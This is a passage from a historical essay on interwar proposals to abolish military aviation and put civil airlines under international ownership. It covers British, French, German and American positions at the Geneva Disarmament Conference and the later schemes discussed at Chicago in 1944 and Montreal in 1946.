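Sir Austen Chamberlain, a Conservative and former foreign secretary, damaged the government's case more than Lansbury did because he accepted most of its premises. He saw no moral difference between bombing and a long-range bombardment or a naval blockade, and he thought the airplane the most humane weapon available on a wild frontier because it could stop trouble before it spread. But he argued that if Britain could claim an exception for the North-West Frontier, France could claim one for Morocco and Italy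 for its North African territory. British aircraft in distant places would be hard to recall for a sudden war in Europe, whereas aircraft in North Africa "could cross to Europe in a night". The exception would therefore have let other powers keep trained bomber forces within reach of European cities. He urged the government to give it up, while accepting that British lives might be lost as a result.

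Amery agreed with Chamberlain about France but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought Britain should abandon the whole proposal to ban bombing if it could not have the exception alone. He also warned that the illogical exception would let governments that disliked the ban for other reasons blame Britain for the conference's failure.

Eden replied that the issue, which had taken up about four hours in 18 months at Geneva, was "minute". If it ever became the only obstacle to a treaty, he said, "a very different situation" would have arisen. The Labour MP Josiah Wedgwood welcomed this as a promise that Britain would give way, and Amery was dismayed for the same reason, though Eden had not quite promised anything. Lansbury's motion lost by 222 votes to 34. The vote was a poor test of opinion on bombing, because the motion was against the government's foreign policy in general, and Chamberlain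 had announced that he would not vote against the government.

Neither side changed its position that summer. When a women's deputation protested to Eden later in July, he told them Britain had special responsibilities in certain areas, according to the newspaper report *Bombing for Police Purposes*. In the spring of 1934, the conference president, Arthur Henderson, went to Paris with a new plan to outlaw bombing. Time reported that it still allowed police bombing in regions "like northwest India and Morocco", so Chamberlain had been right that an exception for Britain would become an exception for France. The plan nevertheless failed to impress the French foreign minister.

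Eden was probably right that police bombing did not cause the treaty to fail. He quoted a Belgian delegate, Maurice Bourquin, who considered the land armaments of continental Europe the core of all the difficulties. But Eden did not resolve a contradiction in the British position. He told the House that abolishing air forces was "infinitely more significant" than banning bombing, since no ban could be secure while military airplanes existed. If Britain needed bombers to hold the frontiers of its empire, it could not give up its air force. A government that took the exception for police bombing seriously had good reason to doubt Britain's interest in abolition.

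### Germany's stated position

Throughout the conference, Germany supported abolishing military aviation. Its delegates were less definite about airlines. Their proposals of February 1932 would have kept airlines under national control, with strict bans on military fittings and training. At the sitting of 27 May 1933, four months after Hitler took office, Rudolf Nadolny said that Germany would go "to all possible lengths" to stop anyone using civil airplanes for military purposes.

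Nadolny's statement neither accepted nor refused internationalization. If other governments had agreed on an international owner for Luft-Hansa, Germany could have accepted on the basis of his words or replied that inspection was enough. Germany never had to choose at the conference, because the other powers never agreed on a scheme to offer.

Observers drew different conclusions. In the July debate, Lansbury said that young Germans were being told that everybody must fly, and that large numbers were in training. In March 1934, five months after Germany had left the conference, The Spectator (1934) still wrote that states could probably reach a reasonable convention if Britain came to terms with Germany on abolishing military aviation and with France on security. Junkers received orders for the bomber version of the Ju 52 that same year. Germany's public offer alone cannot show whether an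 earlier government would have kept such a bargain, but by 1934 it was a poor guide to what Germany was doing.

### "Opposed in terms"

According to Hansard, on 30 July 1934 the Labour MP Seymour Cocks asked Simon which governments had declared themselves opposed in principle to the internationalization, international control or supervision of civil aviation. Simon cited the declaration of April 1933. Apart from that, he said, he knew of no government that had opposed internationalization or international control "in terms" (explicitly). He added that other governments had reached no general agreement on the principle, "pending the working out of some effective practical scheme". In a second answer, he said he did not think any government had explicitly opposed abolishing military aviation either, but that abolition was generally recognized as impracticable without measures to prevent the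 misuse of airliners.

The first answer seems accurate, but it is easy to read too much into it. Simon treated internationalization and international control together, so a government that would have accepted inspectors but never the French Unions did not count as an opponent. The phrase "in terms" also excluded from the opponents every government that had asked for more study, reserved its position or kept quiet.

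Britain had neither opposed nor proposed internationalizing civil aviation, but the government would not say plainly that it had made no such proposal. In June 1935 an MP asked whether it had ever made one. Eden listed three British papers, the latest from January 1934, and said they concerned "supervision or international control of civil aviation, not internationalisation" (Hansard, 1935). When the MP concluded that the government had never proposed internationalization, Eden advised him to study the answer before reaching that conclusion.

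By the middle of 1933, the main public positions were these:

| Government | What it supported | Its condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| France | A ban on bombing; a European union to run public air transport | Security guarantees in the same agreement |
| Britain | A ban on bombing; a study of abolishing air forces | Police bombing; airlines to stay in national hands |
| Germany | Abolition of air forces; measures against military use of airliners | The same rules for every state |
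| United States | A ban on all bombing everywhere | No international control of airlines outside Europe |

Every government in the table could truthfully say it supported substantial air disarmament, but their conditions were incompatible. France would not give up bombers with only British inspection as a safeguard, and the United States objected to the exception Britain insisted on. Germany would not accept equal rules that took effect only after a long study, during which its neighbors kept their aircraft. Because a delegation could refuse another government's condition without rejecting the principle, the proposal could fail without any government opposing it.

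The conference's procedure made this easier. Eden told the House of Commons in July 1933 that votes at international conferences "decide nothing at all except to show where differences of opinion lie", and he preferred private talks between the heads of delegations. He may well have been right that a vote could not compel a great power to disarm, but a vote would have been useful here because governments would have had to choose publicly between the Unions and inspection. The Air Commission's votes on offensive aircraft had revealed a lot about which governments wanted what.

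Some of the silence was deliberate. On 28 January 1933 the US government advised its delegation to avoid any declaration on the second French plan until the situation was clearer, and it approved only a brief statement a few days later. In March it told the delegation to confine its remarks on the British draft to very general terms, according to the US State Department. Anyone who read only the speeches could have mistaken this reticence for indifference or mild approval. In this case, the government's instructions are a better guide than its public statements to how far it would go.

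The proposal was never formally rejected, so its supporters could keep asking about it. Hansard (1934) printed the air conclusions of July 1932 alongside the General Commission's closing resolutions of June 1934. A year later Geoffrey Mander told the House that a plan to abolish military aviation, internationalize civil aviation and set up an international air police was still before the conference's air committee. He asked whether Eden would have the conference reconvened to discuss it. Germany had by then been gone for twenty months, and Eden answered that reconvening would serve no useful purpose until all the principal powers could take part (Hansard, 1935).

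## Why the proposals failed: government archives and historians' explanations

By late September 1933, Britain, France and the United States had agreed on a version of the MacDonald draft that left every airline in national hands. Germany walked out three weeks later, and the conference never produced a treaty. The plan for international airlines therefore failed before the conference did, and the two failures may have different causes. Britain opened its cabinet records from these years in 1968, and historians have since used them and the French archives to compare what ministers told each other with what they said at Geneva.

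### The French defense council

Louis Aubert, a drafter of the plan, privately called common action "unreal" on 6 January 1932, a month before Tardieu presented the plan. He was writing a note to the prime minister for a defense council meeting, where ministers and military chiefs discussed policy for the conference. Davies reports that Aubert considered the plan "real as a tactic" and thought the conference had a "demagogic and theatrical reality" of its own, in which governments tried to win over world opinion with simple ideas. Davies takes the note and the council's minutes as support for Major-General A. C. Temperley, a British military adviser at Geneva, who wrote in 1938 that the plan's authors "did not mean to disarm at all".

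In the note, Aubert called joint action against an aggressor unreal. His doubts undermine the military half of the aviation scheme, since the League could not have used its bombers or requisitioned airliners without joint action. But a French official could have doubted that Britain would ever fight for Poland and still have wanted Luft-Hansa under international management.

France's second plan seems to have been more than a performance that the generals could ignore. An internal note of 4 October 1932, explaining why a new plan was needed, warned of France's "political isolation". It predicted that, without a French plan for controlled disarmament, the world would blame France for the conference's failure and German rearmament would lead to catastrophe. The concern with blame is close to Aubert's thinking, but the fear of what would follow a failure seems genuine.

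The generals took the plan seriously. General Maxime Weygand, the head of the army, objected in the defense council that replacing continental armies with militias would leave France defenseless. Paul-Boncour went ahead anyway. Weygand could only denounce the "Destructive Plan" and its "salon bolshevism", and Tardieu complained in a newspaper that it abandoned the essentials of his own scheme. Davies infers that Paul-Boncour was sincere, and Paul-Boncour was at least willing to suffer politically for the plan. But Weygand objected mainly to the militias, so the quarrel is weak evidence of how much anyone in Paris cared about a European airline union.

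### The British cabinet decides early

On 15 December 1931 the British cabinet decided to offer no security guarantees in Europe beyond those of the 1925 Locarno treaties, in which Britain had guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. The main reason, according to a summary of the government's discussions a week earlier, was that the British public would not accept more military commitments. The historians Dick Richardson and Carolyn Kitching, whom Davies quotes, argue that this decision "effectively killed the conference before it had started".

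The decision also damaged the French aviation plan, which France offered only together with new security commitments. Britain had ruled out such commitments seven weeks before it heard the plan, so internationalization could win British support only if ministers wanted it for its own sake.

Scovill's *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934* traces the British discussions through the cabinet papers. A committee under Simon prepared the government's position over the winter, and three of its five members were the ministers for the army, navy and air force. The committee concluded that if states abolished military aircraft, supremacy would pass to the country with the most civil aircraft, and it was certain that Britain would not be that country.

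On 5 April 1932 more than half the cabinet met to instruct the delegation. They generally agreed that it would be impracticable to internationalize civil aviation, and equally impracticable to ban bombers or all military airplanes. They rejected the idea of internationalization nine days before France supplied its memorandum on how the Unions would work. Baldwin, who was at the meeting, told the House of Commons in November that the subject had "never been investigated". This was true in the sense that he and his colleagues had dismissed it without an investigation.

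On 8 April Lord Londonderry, the air minister, wrote to his colleagues that if states abolished bombers, Britain would have 150 other military aircraft and 35 civil ones, while France would have 1,021 military and 269 civil aircraft and could still drop 210 tons of bombs a day on London. In June the home secretary, Sir Herbert Samuel, told ministers to expect 100 tons on the first day of a war with France, presumably with the French bombers still in service. Both tonnages were guesses, but Londonderry's was more than twice Samuel's even though it assumed that France had given up its bombers.

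Londonderry's figures were also a good argument for internationalization, since a country with 35 civil aircraft had much to gain from a plan that would take many of its neighbor's 269 out of national control. He instead wanted the larger air forces to shrink to the size of the RAF, because he thought Britain had already disarmed. His ministry's fear of French influence over an international service may explain why he did not conclude from his figures that internationalization was worth supporting.

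### Baldwin's secret draft

Five weeks later, on 11 May, the cabinet reopened the question and asked Simon for a paper proposing to abolish military aviation and restrict civil aviation. On 26 May he circulated a draft convention "for the Abolition of Military Aircraft and the Internationalisation of Civil Aviation". Spain had proposed essentially the same thing in a single line in February. Baldwin told a meeting of ministers and Dominion representatives on 6 June that the idea was his own. He had lost patience with what he called interminable arguments between technical experts.

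Scovill gives the replies of the service departments, the Dominions and the secretary of state for India:

| Who replied | Response to the draft |
|---|---|
| War Office | In favor, but it would need more infantry and cavalry, and it strongly opposed replacing the RAF in Iraq with troops |
| Admiralty | In favor, but without air reconnaissance it might need more cruisers |
| Air Ministry | Against, because the RAF would be under a "kind of suspended death sentence" while states negotiated |
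| Secretary of state for India | Mostly against; he expected control of civil aviation to prove impracticable |
| Canada | Undecided, but it considered the French proposals on airlines not feasible |
| South Africa | In favor, if it could keep about one squadron for internal policing |
| Australia | Broadly in favor, but wary of long-term limits because its population might grow |
| New Zealand | In favor, if the agreement was universal |
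| Irish Free State | Broadly in favor, but unable to commit itself on airlines |

More ministers were willing to abolish air forces than to give up control of airlines. The army and navy had competed with the RAF for money throughout the 1920s and had little to lose if it was abolished. Airlines were harder to give up because Canada relied on aircraft to cover its vast territory and the first imperial air route had gone to India. Only Samuel and Lord Snowden, the Lord Privy Seal, fully supported the draft.

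Simon told the meeting to treat the draft as a test of opinion. He also hoped progress on disarmament would make the United States more generous about war debts at the reparations conference in Lausanne that summer. Hoover announced his own disarmament plan on 22 June and later refused to cancel the debts, so the British draft lost much of its purpose. The air section of Britain's public reply to Hoover left out airlines.

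The draft stayed secret. In April 1934, Geoffrey Mander asked MacDonald to publish an internationalization scheme that Mander believed the government had been studying for the past year (Hansard, 1934). MacDonald replied that the subject had been before the government "in all its aspects". The 1932 draft may help explain why ministers answered so carefully when MPs asked what Britain had proposed.

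Philip Noel-Baker, who worked for the conference president, later claimed that Baldwin and Simon wanted to abolish air forces and that Londonderry defeated them. Scovill rejects this because much of the government shared Londonderry's views. Scovill is clearly right about the airlines, since ministers had agreed in April that internationalization was impracticable. But in June the Air Ministry was the only service department to oppose the draft, and Baldwin's original proposal shows that the RAF's survival was less certain than Britain's speeches at Geneva suggested.

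### What governments knew about German rearmament

French intelligence had good evidence before the conference that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. According to Davies, it knew that German military spending was suspiciously high and that the army had too many non-commissioned officers, who could train and lead a much larger force. It also knew that Germany was secretly acquiring forbidden weapons and that German pilots were training in the Soviet Union. The French delegation kept a dossier on this and threatened several times to reveal it.

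This evidence justified France's reluctance to rely on promises, but it also exposed a gap in the French plan, because control of airlines could have dealt with only part of Germany's hidden air power. A European union could have taken over Luft-Hansa's large airliners, but that would not have closed any flying schools in the Soviet Union, and inspectors visiting German airfields would not have found the pilots trained there.

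By the end of November 1933, a British defense committee had reported that Germany had 234 military aircraft, including fighters and bombers, with another 65 under construction and enough orders to bring the total to 400 by the end of 1934. The MacDonald draft would have allowed Germany none. In July 1934 ministers expected Germany to have more than 500 the following year, and the cabinet approved 41½ new squadrons for the RAF. Baldwin, who two years earlier had proposed abolishing the RAF and every other air force, signed the ministers' report.

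These figures help explain why Britain showed so little interest in reviving the question of internationalization after Germany left the conference. They reached the cabinet too late to have influenced its preference for supervision over internationalization in March 1933.

### Which government was to blame

Temperley put much of the blame for the conference's failure on France. The French historian Maurice Vaïsse answers that France had every reason to be difficult. Germany had invaded it twice since 1870, and no sea separated the two countries. In 1919 France had given up its demand for a permanent occupation of the Rhineland in return for British and American promises of help, but both promises lapsed when the US Senate would not ratify the American one.

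The French government became more flexible for about a year after Hitler took power, whereas insecurity alone should have made it more demanding. In June 1933 the prime minister, Edouard Daladier, accepted the substance of the MacDonald draft, provided that states tested its system of supervision for four years before making any reductions. His air minister, Pierre Cot, believed that strict supervision could replace the guarantees that Britain refused to give. Domestic politics also mattered, because the center-left governments needed the support of the Socialists, who wanted disarmament without conditions. French policy hardened again when the right returned to power in 1934.

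Davies argues from this record that France conceded more than any other great power. By September 1933 it no longer insisted on British and American guarantees, on transferring weapons to the League, or on keeping the Versailles restrictions permanently. France also gave ground on airlines, though Davies does not emphasize this. It narrowed its proposed worldwide Unions to a European one, then accepted a draft treaty with no international ownership. France had been the idea's main sponsor, but it had in effect traded the idea away, whatever its delegates still said in public.

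Measuring concessions this way can overstate how much a government gave up if it opened with an enormous demand and then dropped it. If Aubert was right about the first plan, France gave up nothing by dropping parts of it. France would also not have scrapped any weapons for four years. Still, Davies is right that Britain moved much less on security guarantees. It refused new ones in December 1931 and was still refusing them when the conference ended.

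Richardson and Kitching go further, claiming that the British government "wanted to use the conference to legitimise British rearmament". The government papers do show a good deal of indifference. MacDonald wanted the delegation to stress that Britain had already disarmed, and thought it "not very material" whether other countries believed this as long as the British public heard it. In March 1933 Foreign Office officials described the MacDonald draft as "simply a demonstration for internal consumption". *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* calls the idea that Britain had disarmed unilaterally "clearly untenable".

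But a government using the conference as cover for plans to rearm would hardly have cut its air budget by 7 percent in March 1932, or spent that May and June discussing whether to abolish its air force. Britain was less isolated over police bombing than Richardson suggests when he calls it "the laughing stock of Geneva". Scovill reports that in the two days before Hoover's plan became public, the French and American delegations accepted the "necessity" of exempting colonial operations from a bombing ban, although the plan itself called for a total ban.

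### Equality, security and Hitler

Some observers expected deadlock whatever any delegation proposed. In November 1931 Otto Hoetzsch, a historian at the University of Berlin, told a London audience that the French and German positions were "irreconcilable", according to Pemberton's *The Story of International Relations, Part Two*. France wanted security first, then arbitration, then disarmament, while Germany wanted all three together and the same rules for everyone. Simon gave the cabinet much the same warning in March 1932. Ministers told him to keep the issue from becoming acute, because they thought it would be easier to solve later.

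The delay made a solution harder. In April 1932 the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, offered to keep the existing restrictions on Germany's "offensive" weapons if other countries accepted them too and Germany was allowed an army of 200,000 men. Tardieu missed the meeting that was to discuss the offer, saying he had laryngitis, and Brüning fell from power a month later. Davies thinks the terms were unfair to France, which would have lost its heavy weapons while the German army doubled. They were still milder than what Hitler wanted. In December 1933 he asked for an air force a quarter the size of the French, Polish and Czechoslovak air forces combined.

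The clash between Germany's demand for equality and France's demand for security explains the failure of the whole conference better than any one government's bad faith does. It explains the failure of the aviation proposals much less well. The deadlock was a reason to take them more seriously, because in principle they could have helped meet both demands. If every state had abolished its air force, Germany would have had equality in the air without rearming. International ownership of Luft-Hansa would then have given France some protection against the military use of German airliners.

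Hitler's rise to power is an even weaker explanation for the failure of the airline plan. More than six months before he took office, British ministers had called internationalization impracticable and Canada had called the French version unfeasible. Historians disagree about how much he affected the conference as a whole. Temperley thought a treaty was still possible in March 1933. Scovill agrees with John Wheeler-Bennett, who wrote a history of the conference in 1934, that the conference was already failing in July 1932.

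### Airlines, empire and the technical problem

Simon circulated a draft convention only fifteen days after the cabinet asked for one, so the lack of a text did not stop Britain from proposing internationalization. Ministers, though, often spoke as if they were waiting for someone to invent a workable scheme. The technical inquiries had left difficulties over weight limits and convertibility unresolved, and the draft may have been poor, but nobody outside the government had a chance to judge it.

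The objections in the cabinet papers mostly concerned who would control aviation and what Britain might lose. The Air Ministry expected civil flying to grow enormously and thought some countries would never accept limits on it. India and Canada saw aviation as part of their own development. The four governments behind the declaration of April 1933 took a similar position. None of these objections depended on German behavior.

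Businesses also had an interest. According to Hansard's *Civil aviation (internationalisation)*, one MP asked whether the government had heard from the Society of British Aircraft Constructors and from Imperial Airways, the main British airline, and warned that international control would lead to job losses. The Air League, which campaigned for British air power and had once employed Groves as its secretary general, also lobbied ministers. Its members included Captain Balfour, who pressed ministers to protect police bombing and imperial aviation. Most ministers already favored the direction in which the league was pushing them, and *Organised Militarism* finds that it could not claim to have directly influenced government decisions on disarmament.

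### A world order built on aviation

The archives show why ministers refused the idea, but not why so many people outside government wanted it. Zaidi argues that its supporters wanted to use the airplane to build a liberal world order, a much larger aim than removing a danger. Experts working for an international organization would run international airlines, which would bring countries together through trade and travel, and an international air force would enforce the peace. Zaidi calls this outlook technological internationalism. It had a strongly militarist side, because its supporters trusted modern weapons to keep order with few casualties and without mass armies.

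In *Controlling Scientific War*, Zaidi (2021) links this confidence to the British Empire. Aircraft seemed to police huge territories cheaply, and internationalists in the 1920s concluded that they could do the same for the League. The Air Ministry used the same record to argue for keeping the RAF. Londonderry quoted a former high commissioner in Iraq, who wrote that in most cases the "mere appearance" of aircraft was enough to stop a rebellion.

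Historians differ on how much of the enthusiasm came from fear. Holman attributes the popularity of an international air force to the old liberal faith in international law combined with the new theory of the knock-out blow. Zaidi (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, argues that the proposals grew out of national enthusiasm for flying as well as concern about bombing and German aviation. Holman's account fits the cabinet better. In June 1932 Simon and Samuel spoke at length about London's vulnerability, and Scovill reports no minister hoping that international airlines would unite the world. Zaidi's fits the campaigners, who wanted to use air power as well as restrain it.

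The campaigners' ambition made agreement harder, because the more they expected internationalization to achieve, the more authority they had to ask governments to give up. David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal MP who became the best-known British advocate of an international police force, wanted the force to be stronger than any possible enemy, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were outside the League. But the British cabinet would not even extend its guarantees in Europe.

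### Ranking the causes

The causes rank differently for the two failures:

| Explanation | Failure of the conference | Failure of the airline plan |
|---|---|---|
| German equality against French security | Main cause | Minor |
| Britain's refusal of new guarantees | Major | Major |
| National interest in airlines and empire | Minor | Main cause |
| Hitler and German rearmament | Major | Mainly prevented a revival |
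| French insincerity | Minor | Minor |
| Unsolved technical problems | Minor | Moderate; they made delay easy to defend |

Imagining each cause removed is one way to check the ranking. If Germany had stayed at Geneva and accepted the September 1933 terms, the conference might have produced a treaty, but it would have provided for inspection and not for international airlines. If Britain had given France the guarantees it wanted, France would probably have disarmed further, but the United States, Canada and Japan would still have refused to put their aviation under international control. A worldwide system therefore had very little chance in either case.

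A union limited to Europe had better prospects, because the objections in the April 1933 declaration applied only to control outside Europe. France had proposed such a union and Germany had not refused it, but it also needed Britain, which had the weakest fleet of the three and the most to gain from removing large airliners from its neighbors' control. British ministers ruled out internationalization in April 1932, reconsidered it for a few weeks that summer, and afterwards offered only to study how to control airlines.

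## Later attempts at international ownership, 1934 to 1946

If the quarrels of 1932–33 had been the only obstacle to internationalizing aviation, later attempts should have done better. Supporters tried again several times over the next twelve years. In the mid-1930s, British campaigners published schemes that settled many details France had left open in 1932. At a 1944 conference of wartime allies and neutral states, Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the world's main air routes. Two years later the United States, which had refused international control of its own airlines, proposed international ownership of atomic energy.

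### Noel Baker's air police

Philip Noel Baker's plan of 1934 was perhaps the most influential of the British schemes, according to Holman. Instead of the cooperating national squadrons he had proposed in 1927, he now wanted a single International Air Police Force that the League would recruit, equip and pay, and that would owe allegiance to the League alone. At first it would operate only in Europe. Its main features were:

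- **Size and cost:** about 1,000 aircraft, for at most £20 million a year. League members would divide the bill in the same way as the League's ordinary budget.
- **Bases:** Sweden and Spain, with Austria, Switzerland and Greece as possible additions. Noel Baker chose small states because a great power might seize the aircraft and use them. The hangars would be underground and proof against bombs and gas.
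- **Staff:** a commander from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, and well-paid crews from all over Europe, probably on a quota basis.
- **Supply:** aircraft from factories in several parts of the world, so that no aggressor could cut off most of the supply.
- **Weapons:** fighters only.

Noel Baker assumed that states would already have disbanded their air forces. The League's pilots would then face only airliners converted into bombers, which good fighters could easily outfly. The assumption also explains the low cost. European governments were spending about five times as much on their air forces, and their saving of some £80 million a year would come from abolishing those forces, not from any efficiency in the international one.

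In peacetime, detachments of the police force would watch for governments converting airliners into bombers. In a crisis, the force could monitor troop movements, fly in negotiators or patrol a demilitarized zone. If war came, it would intercept the converted airliners and destroy the aerodromes they used, which Noel Baker considered its strongest weapon. He ruled out bombing cities because it would embitter the aggressor's people. But if the aggressor ignored every warning and went on bombing, he expected the League to mobilize the rest of the world's airliners to bomb its cities, escorted by the police force, even though his plan was meant to stop airliners from being used as bombers.

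Philip Mumford, a former RAF officer, thought that a force of interceptors would inevitably end up attacking military targets, and Noel Baker's own plans for enemy aerodromes support this view. The small countries chosen as hosts were unlikely to misuse the League's aircraft, but they were also poorly placed to protect them. Civil war broke out in Spain within two years, and Germany annexed Austria in 1938.

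German rearmament made the figure of 1,000 aircraft too low. By 1937 it was clear that neither Germany nor Italy would join, and L. E. O. Charlton, a socialist and former air commodore, calculated that the force needed to be a third larger than the strongest national air force, or about 3,000 aircraft. At Noel Baker's cost per aircraft, a force of that size would have cost £60 million a year, which members would have had to pay on top of the cost of their own air forces. After the Munich agreement of 1938, Charlton concluded that there was no time left to build the force and that Britain had to rearm.

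### World Airways

In 1935 the journalist Jonathan Griffin published a plan for international ownership of airlines, designed by a committee of which he was secretary. A corporation called World Airways would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome in the world, along with the spare parts and ground equipment. The French Unions of 1932 would have owned only the large aircraft and left the airfields to the states. An International Directorate of Aviation, made up of the transport ministers of the countries at the Disarmament Conference, would supervise World Airways.

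No more than 10 percent of the staff could come from any one country. This would have made it hard for a government to fill the service with its own citizens, though a cap on total staff would not by itself have prevented most of the mechanics at a Berlin aerodrome from being German. World Airways would run the main routes, and the Directorate could let private companies manage the smaller ones. Governments could not subsidize any other airline.

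In a crisis the corporation could withdraw its aircraft from any country involved. Two-thirds of the conference states, including the members of the League's Council but excluding any country at war, would have to agree before the aircraft could be used against an aggressor. This was progress, because France had never specified a voting rule for requisition. But if Griffin's committee meant that every Council member had to agree, one government could still have blocked action.

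Post offices would sell shares in World Airways to the public, and the corporation could not insure its property against war. Millions of shareholders would then lose money in any war, even a distant one, and would press their governments to prevent it. This probably would not have worked, because people already had much stronger reasons to fear war than a few pounds in airline shares, and those reasons had not prevented war.

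Griffin thought governments needed international ownership of airlines or a powerful international air force, and that having more of one would reduce the need for the other. Most campaigners wanted both, in case a government seized the airliners. Some supporters of the air force rejected international airlines. Brigadier-General Edward Spears, a Conservative MP, told the House of Commons in December 1933 that he would be very sorry to fly in anything but an English machine. According to Hansard (1933), he proposed giving the League's air force a monopoly of petrol engines and making civil aircraft use diesel, so that military and civil aircraft would differ as much as battleships and merchant ships. This would have left airlines with their owners, but someone would have had to make sure that no government stored petrol engines.

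In March 1935 the prime minister refused to appoint a committee on an international force, which he still considered neither practicable nor desirable at that time (Hansard, 1935). Later that year, the Labour Party promised an international air police and effective international control of civil aviation in its manifesto, but it lost the election.

### Sovereignty and the superstate

J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, argued that no nation would let the League decide for it whether to go to war. He cited the failure of the Treaty of Mutual Assistance and the Geneva Protocol, which would have committed nations to less. He preferred regional pacts like Locarno, under which allied air forces would act together without giving up their independence.

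The philanthropist David Davies replied that governments had already surrendered that right, since the Covenant forbade them to go to war except under certain conditions. Davies read the law fairly, but he did not answer Spaight, because an international air force would also have taken away each government's choice whether to fight an aggressor.

Other objectors cared more about independence than about law. The military writer J. F. C. Fuller compared a nation that relied on an international police force to a "kept-woman". Harold Balfour, who had defended police bombing in Parliament, applied the argument to airlines in 1935, writing that Britain could not give up the right to develop them for its own needs. Geoffrey Mander replied to such critics that the English, Scots and Welsh had once found it unthinkable to pool their sovereignty, but had done so. His example supported his case less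 well than he intended, because that union had a single parliament and government.

Spaight's other objection, which he took from Lord Thomson, a former Labour air minister, was similar. He argued that an armed League would have to be a superstate, so Europe had to federate before it could have an international air force. Griffin denied that anyone could build an organization capable of running a superstate. But some supporters of the force, including Bertrand Russell and Field Marshal Lord Allenby, openly wanted a world government, which probably made it harder for Griffin to reassure people who feared one.

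Anthony Eden made the most practical case against the force when he replied to Mander in December 1933. A military staff has to plan in advance, he said, so officers from countries A, B and C would have to plan operations together against each of their own countries. The officer from A could listen while his colleagues planned to bomb his capital, or he could leave the room and come back to help plan the bombing of B. He added that he would not "feel the happier in smithereens" because the bomb was international. Eden concluded that the force was possible only in a world that had disarmed far below its existing level.

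Mander had tried to meet this difficulty in advance. The force would attack only converted airliners, so it would have few secret plans, and the League would suspend all nationals of the aggressor from duty. He also listed multinational armies that had fought well, from Marlborough's to the force that marched on Peking during the Boxer rising. But those armies had a common enemy before they assembled, while the League's force would have had to treat any of its own members as a possible enemy. Still, Mander's answer was reasonable for a world without national air forces, and Eden had more or less conceded that the force belonged in such a world. They disagreed mainly about whether to plan the force before or after disarmament.

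Pacifists and socialists had separate doubts about an international force. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist, expected that the force would arrive after a sudden attack was over and could then only devastate the aggressor's country. She also thought that a government expecting the League to rule against it might attack first. The journalist H. N. Brailsford wanted a world federation of socialist states before an international force was created, because he believed the existing League would use it to impose a despotism.

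### The Chicago conference

Interest in the idea revived during the Second World War. By 1944 Spaight had come to see the bomber as the ideal weapon against aggression, and he hoped that the wartime alliance would become the basis of a new international society. In January 1944 Australia and New Zealand agreed to seek an international air transport authority that would own and operate the aircraft on the main international routes. According to the newspaper report *Support for International Control of Airways*, the Australian prime minister, John Curtin, said in March that agreement with the proposal was growing, and the Canadian high commissioner told him that Canada would support it.

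This optimism did not last. The Australian government had two aims, to prevent the misuse of civil air fleets and to avoid a ruinous race for the world's air traffic. But by 26 September it knew that the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the plan, and apparently China too, as it told New Zealand in a cable in DFAT's *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944). In October the two governments settled on four objectives, which the Australian air minister, Arthur Drakeford, set out in a letter, *Drakeford to Curtin* (1944). They would try for each one only if the one before it failed:

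1. An international authority owns the aircraft and operates the services on set international routes.
2. An international authority has executive and economic powers, and assigns routes to national or Commonwealth airlines.
3. States agree only on technical rules, and a single government-owned corporation runs the routes between Commonwealth countries.
4. Commonwealth countries divide those routes among their separate airlines.

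Representatives of 54 nations met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Conference*. The Soviet Union refused to attend. Drakeford told the conference that the authority should be an organ of the planned world security organization, as *International Authority Proposed* reported. Daniel Sullivan of New Zealand moved the proposal about a week into the conference and predicted that competition between private and national interests in aviation would cause another war. Drakeford argued that states could apply sanctions and supervision more easily if they all shared ownership of the airlines, according to the Press Association's *World Aviation*.

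Brazil, seconded by Ecuador, moved an amendment that endorsed international ownership as an objective but called it premature. Adolf Berle, the American assistant secretary of state, supported Brazil. He praised the two dominions but said that the instrument to which nations could entrust so much was, in the words of *Aviation Control*, "still unfashioned." In 1934, Sir John Simon had also cited the lack of a workable scheme. Ten years later there was still no such scheme, and the Brazilian amendment did not assign anyone to design one.

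Afghanistan strongly supported the proposal, and France surprised the conference by supporting it too. After the amendment passed, the French delegate, Max Hymans, asked the conference to at least study international operation, even if only on one main route. The chairman ruled this out of order. A trial on one route would have required states to give up very little sovereignty, and it could have tested claims about cost and efficiency that people had argued over since Bouché's studies for the League.

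Accounts of the vote differ. The newspapers reported that only Australia and New Zealand voted against the amendment. Drakeford cabled home that the conference had carried it "on the voices" and that several other states had dissented (*Drakeford to Forde*, 1944). He had reason to make the defeat look respectable, but nobody counts a voice vote, and a total of two is hard to reconcile with the French and Afghan speeches. In any case, France was the only large airline power on the losing side, and it had just emerged from four years of occupation.

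The United States had both constitutional and commercial reasons to refuse. Berle would not accept any loss of sovereignty. *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), an editorial in New Zealand's Southland Times, observed that the allies had kept national sovereignty in their plan for the United Nations, drafted at Dumbarton Oaks that autumn, and that an airline authority could hardly have more power than the security organization above it. The editorial also pointed out that the United States was ready to expand its air services at once, and that if America and New Zealand opened their airports to each other on equal terms, nearly all the traffic across the Pacific would be American. It acknowledged that Australia and New Zealand were weak in the air and had the most to gain from central control.

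### ICAO and the second try at Montreal

The conference produced a convention on civil aviation and a provisional organization, which became the permanent International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1947. Its work included setting standards for airworthiness, radio, air traffic control and crew licensing. The French Unions would have done much of this too, but ICAO owned no airliners and could not assign routes.

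The conference had not agreed on which airlines could carry passengers where, so the provisional organization tried again at its first assembly, in Montreal in May and June 1946. The American government would not accept any international body with mandatory powers, and it insisted on generous "fifth freedom" rights, which let an airline carry passengers between two foreign countries. The New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946) reports that a draft agreement was nearly acceptable to New Zealand until the United States and Britain announced a separate bargain they had made in Bermuda.

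At the same assembly, the chairman of the British delegation announced that his government, led by Labour since July 1945, considered international ownership of the trunk services the most effective arrangement. Belgium took a similar position. The New Zealand Delegation called Britain the first major state to support the idea officially, although France had done so earlier. British support came late and committed Britain to little, since it had already made its deal with the Americans and favored an ordinary agreement between states until enough other governments wanted international ownership. The assembly referred joint ownership for study.

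Comparing these meetings with Geneva helps to separate the lasting obstacles from the temporary ones:

| | Geneva, 1932–33 | Chicago and Montreal, 1944–46 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Demanded equality of rights | Absent |
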